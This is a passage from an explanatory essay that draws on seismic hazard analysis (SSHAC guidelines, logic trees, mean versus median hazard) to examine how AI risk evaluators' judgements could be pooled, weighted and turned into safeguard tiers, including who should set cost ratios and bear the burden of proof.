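Integrators let the experts keep disagreeing about earthquakes and look for a distribution that they all accept as a fair picture of what the wider scientific community believes. Budnitz and colleagues found that experts with scientific disagreements could agree on such a picture far more easily than on the science. The committee wanted the distribution to capture the "center, body, and range" of informed opinion. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range contains the highest and lowest credible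 values.

This goal also affects how integrators treat an extreme opinion. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity, which means total destruction, would happen throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five with equal weights, that expert would have raised the average probability to at least 20%. Budnitz and colleagues argue that if the expert agrees that only one specialist in a hundred holds this view, the integrator can give it a weight of 1%. The rule is safe only if integrators apply it to views that lack solid data or reasoning, because a lone evaluator can be the first to notice a danger.

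The amount of work depends on the stakes. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, describe four levels of study:

| Level | Who evaluates the models | How they learn about rival views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One analyst or a small team | By reading published work and examining data |
| 2 | One team | Also by contacting the proponents of rival models |
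| 3 | One team | Also by questioning proponents at a series of workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or teams, guided by a facilitator who combines their results | At workshops and in interviews with the facilitator |

A Level 4 study collects several independent assessments, which show whether a different team would have reached the same result. A Level 3 study leaves that question open. Level 4 studies take a lot of time and many experts. The one for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, took four years. Six teams of three experts assessed the sources of earthquakes, and seven more experts assessed ground motion.

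### Criticism and revision

The National Research Council's panel liked the idea of a skilled facilitator and the separation of roles. But it warned that the full process was too costly for most buildings and that some of the recommended statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified. The panel was also unsure whether experts could assess the views of a whole scientific community.

The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) reflect two decades of practice. Under them, a study should represent the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations", which emphasises the quality of a view more than the number of scientists who hold it. Evaluators must leave out models they consider indefensible instead of giving them tiny weights to appear inclusive. The guidelines treat Levels 3 and 4 as equally reassuring to a regulator, and add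 instructions for the simpler Levels 1 and 2 and for updating old studies.

The NRC also tries to keep the consequences of a result from influencing the experts. If a company has already chosen a reactor design, evaluators might favour models that keep the hazard within the design's limits. Analysts should therefore show early results on a rescaled axis, so that evaluators can see which choices matter but not how strong the calculated shaking is. In its survey on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead told employees what their answers would help decide.

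The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove a study has captured the right range, so it relies on a panel of independent reviewers. They follow the project throughout and must confirm in writing that the team considered the relevant models without bias.

The evidence is mixed on whether the more elaborate levels capture more uncertainty. Douglas and colleagues compared two studies of the same four Swiss sites and found wider ranges in the Level 4 study than in a European study that resembled Level 2. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared 30 site studies and found that the level had little effect on the width of the range, although widths varied more among studies that did not follow the SSHAC guidelines. Following the guidelines may therefore make analysts more consistent, but that doesn't show that their ranges are the right width.

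### Logic trees

Analysts usually organise rival views in a *logic tree*, a diagram that branches wherever experts disagree. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at each fork add up to 1. A path through the tree is a complete model of the hazard, and its weight is the product of its branches' weights.

The 2023 US national model has several such forks. For most of the country, three methods of separating aftershocks from other earthquakes have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Two methods of smoothing past earthquakes across the map have weights of 0.4 and 0.6. These two forks alone create six paths, with weights from 0.08 to 0.24.

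In an invented example, three complete models give different yearly rates for the same level of shaking:

| Model | Weight | Yearly rate | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.0003 | 0.00012 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.0020 | 0.00040 |
| Mean | | | 0.00056 |

The weighted median is 0.0003, because the Low model has less than half of the weight and the Low and Middle models together have more than half. The mean is nearly twice as high. Analysts trust the High model least, but it accounts for about 71% of the mean.

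Suppose a rule requires a stronger design if the rate exceeds 2% in 50 years, or about 0.0004 a year. The mean is above this limit and the median is below it, so the design depends on which one the rule uses. It also depends on the models' weights. If the High model's weight fell to 0.1 and the other two shared the rest equally, the mean would be 0.00038, just under the limit. If analysts left out the High model, the mean would be 0.0002. Ake, who works for the NRC, warns that failing to capture uncertainty properly can bias the mean in this way.

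### The argument over the mean

*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005) argues that anyone who needs a single figure for a decision should always use the mean, which fits modern interpretations of probability and cost-benefit analysis. A median can hide a serious danger. If the High model's rate were ten times as high, the mean would rise to about 0.0042 but the median would stay at 0.0003.

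The National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty* gives another objection to percentiles, including the median, which is that they depend on a partly arbitrary division of uncertainty between lack of knowledge and natural variation. In the example, analysts assume that one of the three models is right for every earthquake but don't know which. They could instead assume that 40% of earthquakes behave as the Low model predicts, 40% as the Middle model does and 20% as the High model does. They would then have a single model with a rate of 0.00056. The mean would be unchanged, but the median would rise from 0.0003 to 0.00056 and exceed the limit.

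The council's panel thought the current mean hazard was not always enough. If new research raises the estimate after a plant opens, strengthening the plant can cost far more than its owner would save if the estimate fell by the same amount, so a cautious owner may want to build for more than the current mean. The panel suggested also showing each expert's mean hazard, so that decision-makers could see how their choice would change with a different expert's advice.

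Supporters of percentiles reply that the mean may not match anyone's model. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, illustrate this with two boys who own biased coins. Tim's two coins land heads 30% and 40% of the time, and Tom's three land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins before every toss, about 54% of tosses will be heads. But if the same unknown coin is used for every toss, the long-run share will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues argue that rival earthquake models are like the second case, so analysts should show the whole distribution of results.

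The coin example supports publishing the distribution more than it supports acting on the median. Someone betting on a single toss should use 54%, even though none of the possible coins has that probability. A scientist who wants to learn which coin is in use needs the separate figures. The argument for the mean also assumes that the weights are probabilities, which requires the branches to cover every possibility without overlapping. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer and Scherbaum question whether logic trees meet this requirement in practice. For instance, if two branches are slightly different versions of one theory, that theory may get twice the weight it deserves.

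### The 2023 US national model

*The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* (Petersen, Shumway and colleagues, 2023) provides hazard curves for hundreds of thousands of sites. More than 50 reviewers advised the team, and hundreds of scientists and users attended workshops or supplied technical information. Of the 50 states the model covers, 37 have some record of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more.

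Even with so much data, the team says its model works best only for shaking that happens between once in about 475 years and once in about 10,000 years. At shorter intervals, aftershocks break the assumption that earthquakes are independent, and at longer ones there is too little evidence about prehistoric earthquakes. Hanks and colleagues describe how extending the Yucca Mountain study to events expected once in 100 million years gave estimates of shaking so extreme that researchers began to study whether the ground could physically move that hard.

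OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps* compares the 2023 model's mean and median, and warns that outlying branches can dominate the mean. It also shows how much each disagreement changes the level of shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, so researchers can see which disagreements are worth settling first. Switching between estimates of the regional earthquake rate changes the result by an average of about 20%, and between models of how the Earth's crust deforms, by about 12%. Different treatments of uncertainty in the prehistoric data change it by less than 1%.

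### From a curve back to categories

US building codes turn this continuous hazard into ordered categories again. Code writers first use the hazard curve to find the shaking for which a building should have a theoretical 1% chance of collapse in 50 years. Near some very active faults, they cap the result using a deterministic estimate. Engineers then adjust for the soil, take two-thirds of the value as the design shaking, and look up the building's *seismic design category*, from A to F. ASCE 7, the US standard for the loads that buildings must withstand, has these boundaries for the rapid shaking that most affects short, stiff buildings:

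| Design shaking | Ordinary building | Essential building, such as a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.167g | A | A |
| 0.167g to under 0.33g | B | C |
| 0.33g to under 0.50g | C | D |
| 0.50g or more | D | D |

A similar table for slower shaking can move a building into a higher category, and buildings at sites with the strongest slow shaking are in category E or F.

Near a category boundary, a small difference in estimated shaking can change the building requirements. An ordinary office with a design shaking of 0.49g is in category C, where a concrete frame that resists earthquakes by bending may use intermediate reinforcement. At 0.50g, the office is in category D, where the same frame must meet stricter reinforcement requirements. Experts can easily disagree by more than this. In the 2023 model, the highest estimate of the regional earthquake rate gives peak shaking about 35% stronger,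 on average, than the lowest. Revisions to the model can also move a site across a boundary even though the ground has not changed. Petersen and colleagues report substantial increases and decreases in the estimates since earlier versions.

In every category except A, engineers still use the design shaking to calculate the forces a building must resist, so the required strength rises gradually within a category. Moving to a higher category changes requirements that are hard to vary by degrees, such as which kinds of frame builders may use. AI developers could similarly increase monitoring with the estimated risk and use tiers to decide whether the public gets access to a model.

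### What AI evaluators would need

An AI hazard curve could show how often per year a system would be expected to cause more than a given number of deaths, but nobody has an agreed curve of this kind. The exceedance probabilities from the invented AI panel are not a substitute, because they describe uncertainty about what the system can do. When evaluator B gives tier 3 or higher a probability of 0.40, B is not predicting a disaster in 40% of years. To get a yearly rate, B would also need to estimate how many people would try to misuse the system, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do.

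AI evaluators also have few complete rival models to put in a logic tree. The 2023 seismic model includes five models of how the crust deforms, built from geological and satellite evidence. Five AI evaluators who read the same test results may give different probabilities even if they don't have five developed accounts of how harm would happen. A logic tree would still help them organise their doubts about a threshold's wording. Evaluator E's calculation for the broad and strict readings of "replace a specialist" was a small logic tree.

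The shortage of event data is harder to overcome. Large earthquakes are rare, but seismologists have data on thousands of small ones and a well-tested pattern that relates the two. In many regions, earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. Nobody has shown that minor AI incidents predict catastrophes in a similar way. Even with its better data, seismic hazard analysis has critics. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) object in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* that nobody has validated it by objective testing.

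AI risk also changes faster than most seismic risk. The closest parallel is the earthquakes that companies cause by injecting wastewater underground. Petersen and colleagues leave these earthquakes out of the national model because their rate can change quickly when companies change how they operate. The US Geological Survey covered them in separate one-year forecasts until 2018. Because AI risk depends on what developers, attackers and defenders do next, an AI hazard estimate would also need to expire after a short time.

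The SSHAC roles don't depend on earthquake data, so AI developers could adopt them now. The staff who built a model could act as proponents and explain why they consider it safe. Evaluators with no stake in the launch could question them and the proponents of other views. A separate integrator could then publish each evaluator's probabilities and show which disagreements most affected the tier.

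## How should several evaluators' judgements be combined?

An integrator can publish every evaluator's tier distribution, but a developer or regulator usually wants one overall judgement as well. The evaluators can vote, talk until they agree, or have their probabilities combined by a stated rule, which is called *pooling*. These methods can produce different answers from the same opinions.

### Votes and pools

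In a vote, the invented panel chooses tier 2 by three to two. A *linear pool* averages the evaluators' probabilities for each tier. For tier 4, the average is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.15) / 5 = 0.10. In a *logarithmic pool*, the organiser multiplies the five probabilities for each tier, takes the fifth root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A simple *multiplicative pool* leaves out the root.

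| Rule | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Linear pool | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.25 |

A vote makes sense when the panel has to make a yes-or-no decision, everyone should have an equal say, and the members can't or won't give probabilities. It is also harder to influence by exaggerating. If D raised their probability of tier 3 or higher from 0.80 to 0.95, the linear pool would rise from 0.47 to 0.50, but the vote would stay the same. However, a vote ignores everything except each person's first choice.

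Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) defends the linear pool as a fair compromise between people, though not as the best use of their evidence. The linear pool's probability for an outcome depends only on the evaluators' probabilities for that outcome, so splitting or merging other categories doesn't change it. The logarithmic pool lacks this property. If the organiser asked only whether the system was in tier 3 or higher, the logarithmic pool would give 0.47 instead of 0.50. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2025), two people each think there is a 50% chance of no rain, but the logarithmic pool puts that chance at 52% because they disagree about whether any rain would be light or heavy.

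An advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after the evaluators' probabilities are combined. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if the system is in tier 3 or higher than if it is in a lower tier. The linear pool gives tier 3 or higher a probability of 0.61 if the evaluators update their own probabilities before the organiser averages them, and 0.64 if the organiser averages first and then updates the average. The logarithmic pool gives 0.67 in both cases. Dietrich and List point out that when the order matters, someone can influence the result by choosing when to release information. An AI developer often controls when evaluators see its test results. Elkin and Pettigrew are less worried about the order, because they argue that someone who expected the new evidence may deserve more weight after it arrives,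 in which case the weights shouldn't stay fixed.

The logarithmic pool's main weakness is that if one evaluator gives a tier zero probability, the pool does too, whatever the others think. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect". D gives tier 1 no chance, so the pool rules it out. If D had moved one percentage point from tier 2 to tier 1, the pool would have given tier 1 a 6% chance. This veto does little damage because it only removes the safest tier. But if C had given tier 4 a 0% chance instead of 5%, the logarithmic pool would have ruled out tier 4, even though D gives it a 20% chance. The linear pool would still have given it 9%, which makes it a safer default when the highest tier matters most. An organiser who prefers the logarithmic pool should reject zeros unless the evaluator can show that the tier is impossible.

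### Reporting the spread

The linear pool does not show how much the evaluators disagree. It would have been the same if all five had given the averaged distribution of 0.08, 0.45, 0.37 and 0.10. A pooled 47% chance of tier 3 or higher can come from a panel whose members all estimate 47% or from one whose estimates range from 20% to 80%, so anyone who publishes the pooled figure should also publish the range of estimates.

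An interval around the average doesn't show how much evaluators disagree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if governments and companies took no additional measures. Like the narrow ranges in the Guam kingfisher study, this interval describes uncertainty about the average. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were.

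For questions with a single answer on a five-point scale, Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The invented panel's labels narrowly fail this test. All five are within one tier of the median, tier 2, but exactly 60% are on it. If E had chosen tier 2, the panel would have passed.

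This rule has several limits:

- It makes no allowance for agreement by chance, which is common when evaluators put most systems in the same tier.
- It treats all steps between tiers as equal, so a dispute over tiers 3 and 4 counts the same as one over tiers 1 and 2.
- It ignores how sure people are. Saeri and colleagues did not apply it to the experts' distributions of harm, because standard consensus thresholds don't suit distributions.

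Agreement also varied along the scale. When the experts rated how vulnerable different groups were, they reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of this difference, because experts who would have gone above the top rating had to give the top rating instead.

### Discussion and the IDEA protocol

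Evaluators who discuss a system can correct misunderstandings and share evidence that no formula could recover from their probabilities. But if they have to reach a consensus, they may defer to the most senior or most stubborn person in the room. The IDEA protocol tries to keep the benefits of discussion without requiring agreement. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, describe its four stages:

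1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the problem and makes a private estimate.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's estimates and talk about the reasons for them.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a final estimate, which may be the same as before.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser pools the final estimates, usually with equal weights.

For each quantity, organisers often ask experts for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. Experts who choose their own confidence level tend to be less overconfident than those asked for a range at a fixed level, such as 90%. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for people who run clinical trials, recommends removing names from the first estimates so that seniority and reputation have less influence on the discussion.

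Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol on a question about AI-assisted cybercrime. They told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating malware without AI, then showed the experts five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest an AI model could solve. The experts worked in two groups with the same information.

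On the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest human team about four hours, the three experts in one group initially said 40%, 55% and 60%, then 55%, 60% and 60% after discussion. The two in the other group started at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. Discussion reduced disagreement within each group but increased the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. One group had come to think that a model with such skills would greatly help criminals who lacked them, while the other thought that little could be learned from isolated puzzles about the messy work of making real malware.

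This is weak evidence about how panels usually behave, because there were only five experts and they discussed each puzzle for only five minutes. But it shows that agreement within a group can mislead. If Murray and colleagues had convened only one group, they would have reported about 58% or about 33%, with little sign that equally qualified people might have settled on the other figure. Organisers with enough evaluators should run at least two separate groups and publish both results.

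The pilot also showed why some discussion is necessary. One expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30% after the group talked. Murray and colleagues left out the answers of two other experts, who had misread the question. Participants also asked how strong the victim's defences were and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. A pooling rule alone would have averaged their estimates without revealing that they rested on different assumptions.

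In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a later plan for using IDEA on AI risks, organisers focus the discussion on the largest disagreements in the first estimates. Experts don't have to reach consensus or change their answers. The method takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calculates that a single ransomware scenario would have needed 50 best guesses from each expert, each with a range and a written reason. To reduce the burden, the study's organisers did not ask about steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time.

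### Weighting evaluators by tested accuracy

Evaluators who know more arguably deserve more weight, but they are hard to identify. Hemming and colleagues note that age, experience and reputation among colleagues rarely identify the best judge in advance. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts instead answer 10 to 15 calibration questions from their field, for which the organiser knows the answers or soon will. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

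Cooke's method scores experts on statistical accuracy and information (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). Statistical accuracy measures how plausible an expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. If an expert's 90% ranges were reliable, at least two out of ten would miss the true value about 26% of the time, but at least seven would miss it only about once in 110,000 sets of ten. Narrower ranges earn a higher information score. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off usually get no weight.

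According to *Expert Elicitation*, fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate on these tests. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel to test whether the differences between experts were due to luck. The reshuffled panels almost never showed differences as large as the real ones, so some experts do seem to perform better than others.

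Researchers rarely learn the true answers to the questions a panel was convened to answer, so they compare weighting methods by setting the weights using some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. In an early check, Robert Clemen found that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have been chance. Colson and Cooke later found an advantage for Cooke's weights in 26 of 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues found one in 42 of 49. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both later reviews, but the results are too consistent to dismiss.

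The weighted panels' advantage came from their narrower ranges. On new questions, they were more informative than the equally weighted panels but somewhat less statistically accurate, with average accuracy scores of 0.43 and 0.54 respectively. That is a good trade for many engineering questions, but it is less attractive for AI tiers if the narrower distribution leaves out a small chance of catastrophe. When Hemming and colleagues added Cooke's weights to an IDEA study of the Great Barrier Reef, they concluded that the weights could improve the results but were not guaranteed to.

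Unequal weights could change the invented panel's result. Giving D 40% of the weight and the others 15% each would raise the probability of tier 3 or higher from 0.47 to 0.55, while giving C the 40% instead would lower it to 0.40. To justify such weights, an organiser could ask evaluators to predict the results of tests that nobody has run yet, such as how many of 20 novices will complete a laboratory task with the model's help. This would show who is overconfident about test results, but the best forecaster of test results might still be a poor judge of whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Until someone shows that the skill carries over, equal weights are better for the main result, with the weighted figure published as a check.

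The same data support asking evaluators for full distributions even if the panel wants a single answer. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging middle estimates typically produced errors about 1.46 times as large as those from pooling the distributions with equal weights.

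### Shared tests, private evidence and employers

Averaging works best when evaluators make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. AI evaluators often read the same test results, so they may all make the same one. If every pair of evaluators' errors has a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then *n* evaluators are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

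independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, five evaluators are worth about 1.5 and twenty are worth only 1.6. A developer would then gain much more from one evaluator who ran different tests than from fifteen more who read the same report.

Whether evaluators share evidence also affects which pooling method to use. Dietrich and List recommend logarithmic pooling when everyone has the same information. If five people read the same report and each put the chance of danger at 90%, the panel's answer should be 90%. When each person has separate private evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling, because agreement should then make the panel more confident. If two evaluators start at 50% and each reaches 90% after running a different test, the combined probability is nearly 99%.

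Multiplication can go badly wrong if the evaluators share evidence. It gives the invented panel a 0.02% chance of tier 4, although no evaluator puts the chance below 5%. The rule assumes that everyone started with 25% on each tier, and it treats each figure below 25% as separate evidence against tier 4. If all five evaluators had read the same reassuring report, the rule would count it five times.

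Most AI panels fall between these cases, with members sharing some evidence and holding some privately. The simplest remedy is for members to share as much evidence as possible before they make their final estimates. If confidentiality prevents this, the organiser should separately report the conclusions of those with fuller access. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an intelligence chief who sees every report, while each officer sees only a few. If they all started from the same beliefs, the group can reasonably adopt the chief's opinion. By the same argument, if E had seen everything the others had and also the developer's non-public results, E's 0.65 might be a better guide than the panel's 0.47.

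With AI, however, the people who have seen the most evidence often work for the developer, which may benefit from a lower tier. Suppose A and C are employees. Their average probability for tier 3 or higher is 0.25, while the average for the other three is 0.62. Publishing both figures beside the overall 0.47 would show how much the result depends on the developer's staff. If the employees acted only as proponents, as in the SSHAC process, the panel's figure would be 0.62.

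Adding AI systems to the panel would not solve the problem of dependence. Ten copies of one model would share its training and probably many of its mistakes, so an organiser should not count them as ten evaluators. Several studies have used language models in place of human experts, and one of them, cited in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), found only a moderate correlation between the models' ratings and people's.

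### Narrow questions or overall risk

Organisers also have to decide whether to ask for the overall risk from a model or to divide an attack into steps, ask about each one and calculate the total. Murray and colleagues asked only about the malware step of an attack that also included gaining access through deceptive emails and moving through the victim's network.

People who favour narrow questions argue that experts find them easier to answer and are more likely to imagine the same situation. Reviewers can also see why experts disagree. For example, two experts may disagree about the total damage because one expects more attacks and the other expects each attack to succeed more often. Reviewers could not see this from estimates of the total alone.

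Critics reply that experts may agree on every step but still reject the model that combines them. The published result then hides this disagreement because the organisers chose the model. The model may also leave out important effects. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals may attempt them, while victims may spend more on defence. A model with a fixed number of attacks and unchanging defences misses both effects, which an expert asked about the total can take into account.

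Small errors can also accumulate. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the experts estimate 60% for every step, the calculated figure is nearly 8%. But an expert who estimates the total directly may do the same multiplication badly and without showing it.

Asking both kinds of question would be sensible. Evaluators could estimate the overall risk privately, answer the narrow questions, and then see the overall risk their answers imply. If someone's direct estimate was 20% and the calculated one was 3%, the organiser could ask what was missing from the calculation. The evaluator might name another route to harm, which the organiser could add for everyone, or might decide that 20% was too high.

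## How should one tier be chosen when action depends on it?

The linear pool gives the invented panel a 47% chance that its system is in tier 3 or higher, but the developer must either install the tier 3 safeguards or do without them. Both choices can go wrong. Let *C* be the cost of installing safeguards that the system doesn't need, including blocked research and lost customers. Let *L* be the cost of lacking safeguards that it does need. If *p* is the probability that the system needs them, the expected cost of installing them is (1 − *p*) × *C* and the expected cost of doing without is *p* × *L*. Installing them is cheaper when

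*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If omitting needed safeguards is three times as bad as imposing needless ones, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. The pooled probability of tier 3 or higher is nearly twice that, and four of the five evaluators are above the cut-off, with only C below it at 0.20. The tier 3 safeguards should therefore apply, even though the panel's majority label, tier 2, would not trigger them. Evaluators A and B both chose tier 2, but the probabilities they give for tier 3 or higher are 0.30 and 0.40, so they should want the safeguards too.

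The rule does not always favour caution. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same formula for deciding whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order. For its main results, the paper treats wrongly departing from the order as half as bad as wrongly keeping to it. A kidney therefore stays in the usual order only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

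Weather forecasters often use a slightly different cut-off, *C* / *L*, where *C* is the price of the precautions whether or not the bad weather comes. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, precautions cost a tenth as much as the damage bad weather would do without them, so people should take them when the chance of bad weather exceeds 10%. With *L* three times *C*, this cut-off is 0.33, and A would no longer want the safeguards. The two formulas give the same cut-off if *L* in the first one excludes what the safeguards would have cost anyway, so whoever sets the costs has to specify which version they mean.

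### How the cost ratio changes the answer

| Cost of missing safeguards, compared with needless ones | Cut-off | Evaluators above it | Does the pooled 0.47 exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.67 | D | No |
| The same | 0.50 | D, E | No |
| Twice as much | 0.33 | B, D, E | Yes |
| Three times as much | 0.25 | A, B, D, E | Yes |
| Nine times as much | 0.10 | All five | Yes |

The pooled answer changes when *L* is about 1.13 times *C*. People who disagree about whether *L* is three times or three hundred times *C* can therefore still agree to install the safeguards. They need to agree on the ratio only when the pooled probability is close to someone's cut-off.

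*L* should include only the loss that the safeguards would prevent. If it were the full cost of a catastrophe, the cut-off would be so low that almost every model would need the strictest safeguards. In an invented example, a tier 3 system without safeguards has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and safeguards would halve that chance, so *L* is $500 million. If needless safeguards cost $50 million, the cut-off is about 0.09.

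Suppose instead that attackers could easily switch to a competitor's model, so the safeguards would reduce the chance of harm by only a tenth. *L* falls to $100 million and the cut-off rises to 0.33. Anthropic uses this reasoning when it complains that one company's safeguards do little good if others release equally capable models without them. The reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company follows it, they could all leave out safeguards that would have been worthwhile if they had acted together.

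### Choosing between several tiers

With more than two options, the developer needs a table giving the loss for each combination of chosen tier and true tier. It then chooses the tier with the lowest expected loss. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to the UK Met Office's green, yellow, amber and red warnings. It uses two hypothetical loss tables, one for a member of the public, who pays for precautions and storm damage, and one for a forecaster, who is embarrassed by false alarms and missed storms.

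The researchers sorted rainfall forecasts into eight categories. For six of them, the two tables led to different warnings, and the forecaster's table never led to a red one. Applying the same tables to the invented panel's pooled distribution, with green as tier 1 and red as tier 4, gives these expected losses:

| Tier chosen | Using the public's losses | Using the forecaster's losses |
|---|---|---|
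| 1 | 74.1 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 39.6 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 28.4 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 31.0 |

Tier 4 is the best choice under the public's losses and tier 3 under the forecaster's, while most evaluators voted for tier 2. Losses from rain can't be used to choose a tier for an AI system, but the example shows that evaluators can agree on every probability and still not agree on a tier until somebody specifies the losses.

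### Who should set the ratio?

An AI developer is a poor choice to set the cut-off, because it bears much of the cost of needless safeguards but only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose the harm to society from missing safeguards (*L*) is three times the cost of needless ones (*C*), and the developer bears all of *C* but only a tenth of *L*. The developer would then add safeguards only if the probability that they were needed was above 77%, while the cut-off for society as a whole would be 25%. It could accept the panel's estimate of 47% and still leave the safeguards out.

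Weather forecasters have a milder version of this conflict. In an earlier draft, *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou and colleagues calculated how often each party's preferred warnings would fail, using slightly different losses. Both sets of warnings produced false alarms about 1% of the time, but the forecaster's would have been too low for 25% of the heaviest rainfall, compared with 3% for a householder's. In the published paper, Economou and colleagues warn that forecasters may adjust warnings to suit themselves unless users' losses are clearly defined and reported. They think an agency is "on shaky ground" if it can't quantify its losses and let outsiders scrutinise them.

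Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the US Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The EU's Code of Practice lets AI companies choose how much risk is acceptable but requires them to define their criteria in advance. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. The company could still choose a lenient tolerance at the start.

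It would be better for a government, or a panel that includes people outside the industry, to set the ratio while evaluators supply the probabilities. The developer knows most about what its safeguards cost but has a reason to exaggerate, so it should publish its estimate for others to check. Researchers and customers who would lose access also bear part of *C*, so they should have a say. As with the Red List's risk tolerance, whoever sets the ratio should do so before seeing the evidence on a particular model.

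### Burden of proof

The burden of proof falls on whoever loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If a model stays in the lower tier until someone shows that it is dangerous, the burden is on those who suspect danger, whereas if it goes in the higher tier until someone shows that it is safe, the burden is on the developer. A cut-off below 0.5 for the probability that the model needs the safeguards puts the burden on the developer and sets how much the developer has to show. With a cut-off of 0.25, the developer must bring that probability down to 25%, but doesn't have to prove that the model is harmless, which would be impossible.

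The burden matters most for rare harms, because ordinary tests reveal little about them. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much a clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose a system in tier 3 or higher would respond harmfully to 1 in 100 test prompts, and a safer one to 1 in 200. By Kaur's formula, a clean result on 520 prompts would lower the panel's probability that the system is in tier 3 or higher from 47% to about 6%, well below the cut-off. If the rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result would lower it only to 41%.

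Getting from 47% to 25% would then take about 1,960 clean prompts. With rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, it would take about 196,000, nearly twice Kaur's example of a practical limit. A developer with the burden of proof would need another kind of evidence. A developer without that burden could run a few hundred prompts, find nothing and keep the model in the lower tier, even though the test had almost no chance of finding the problem.

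Developers can meet the burden with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours making developers responsible for these arguments, but adds that governments would need the capacity to evaluate them. Without that capacity, a developer could meet the burden with a long document that nobody was able to challenge.

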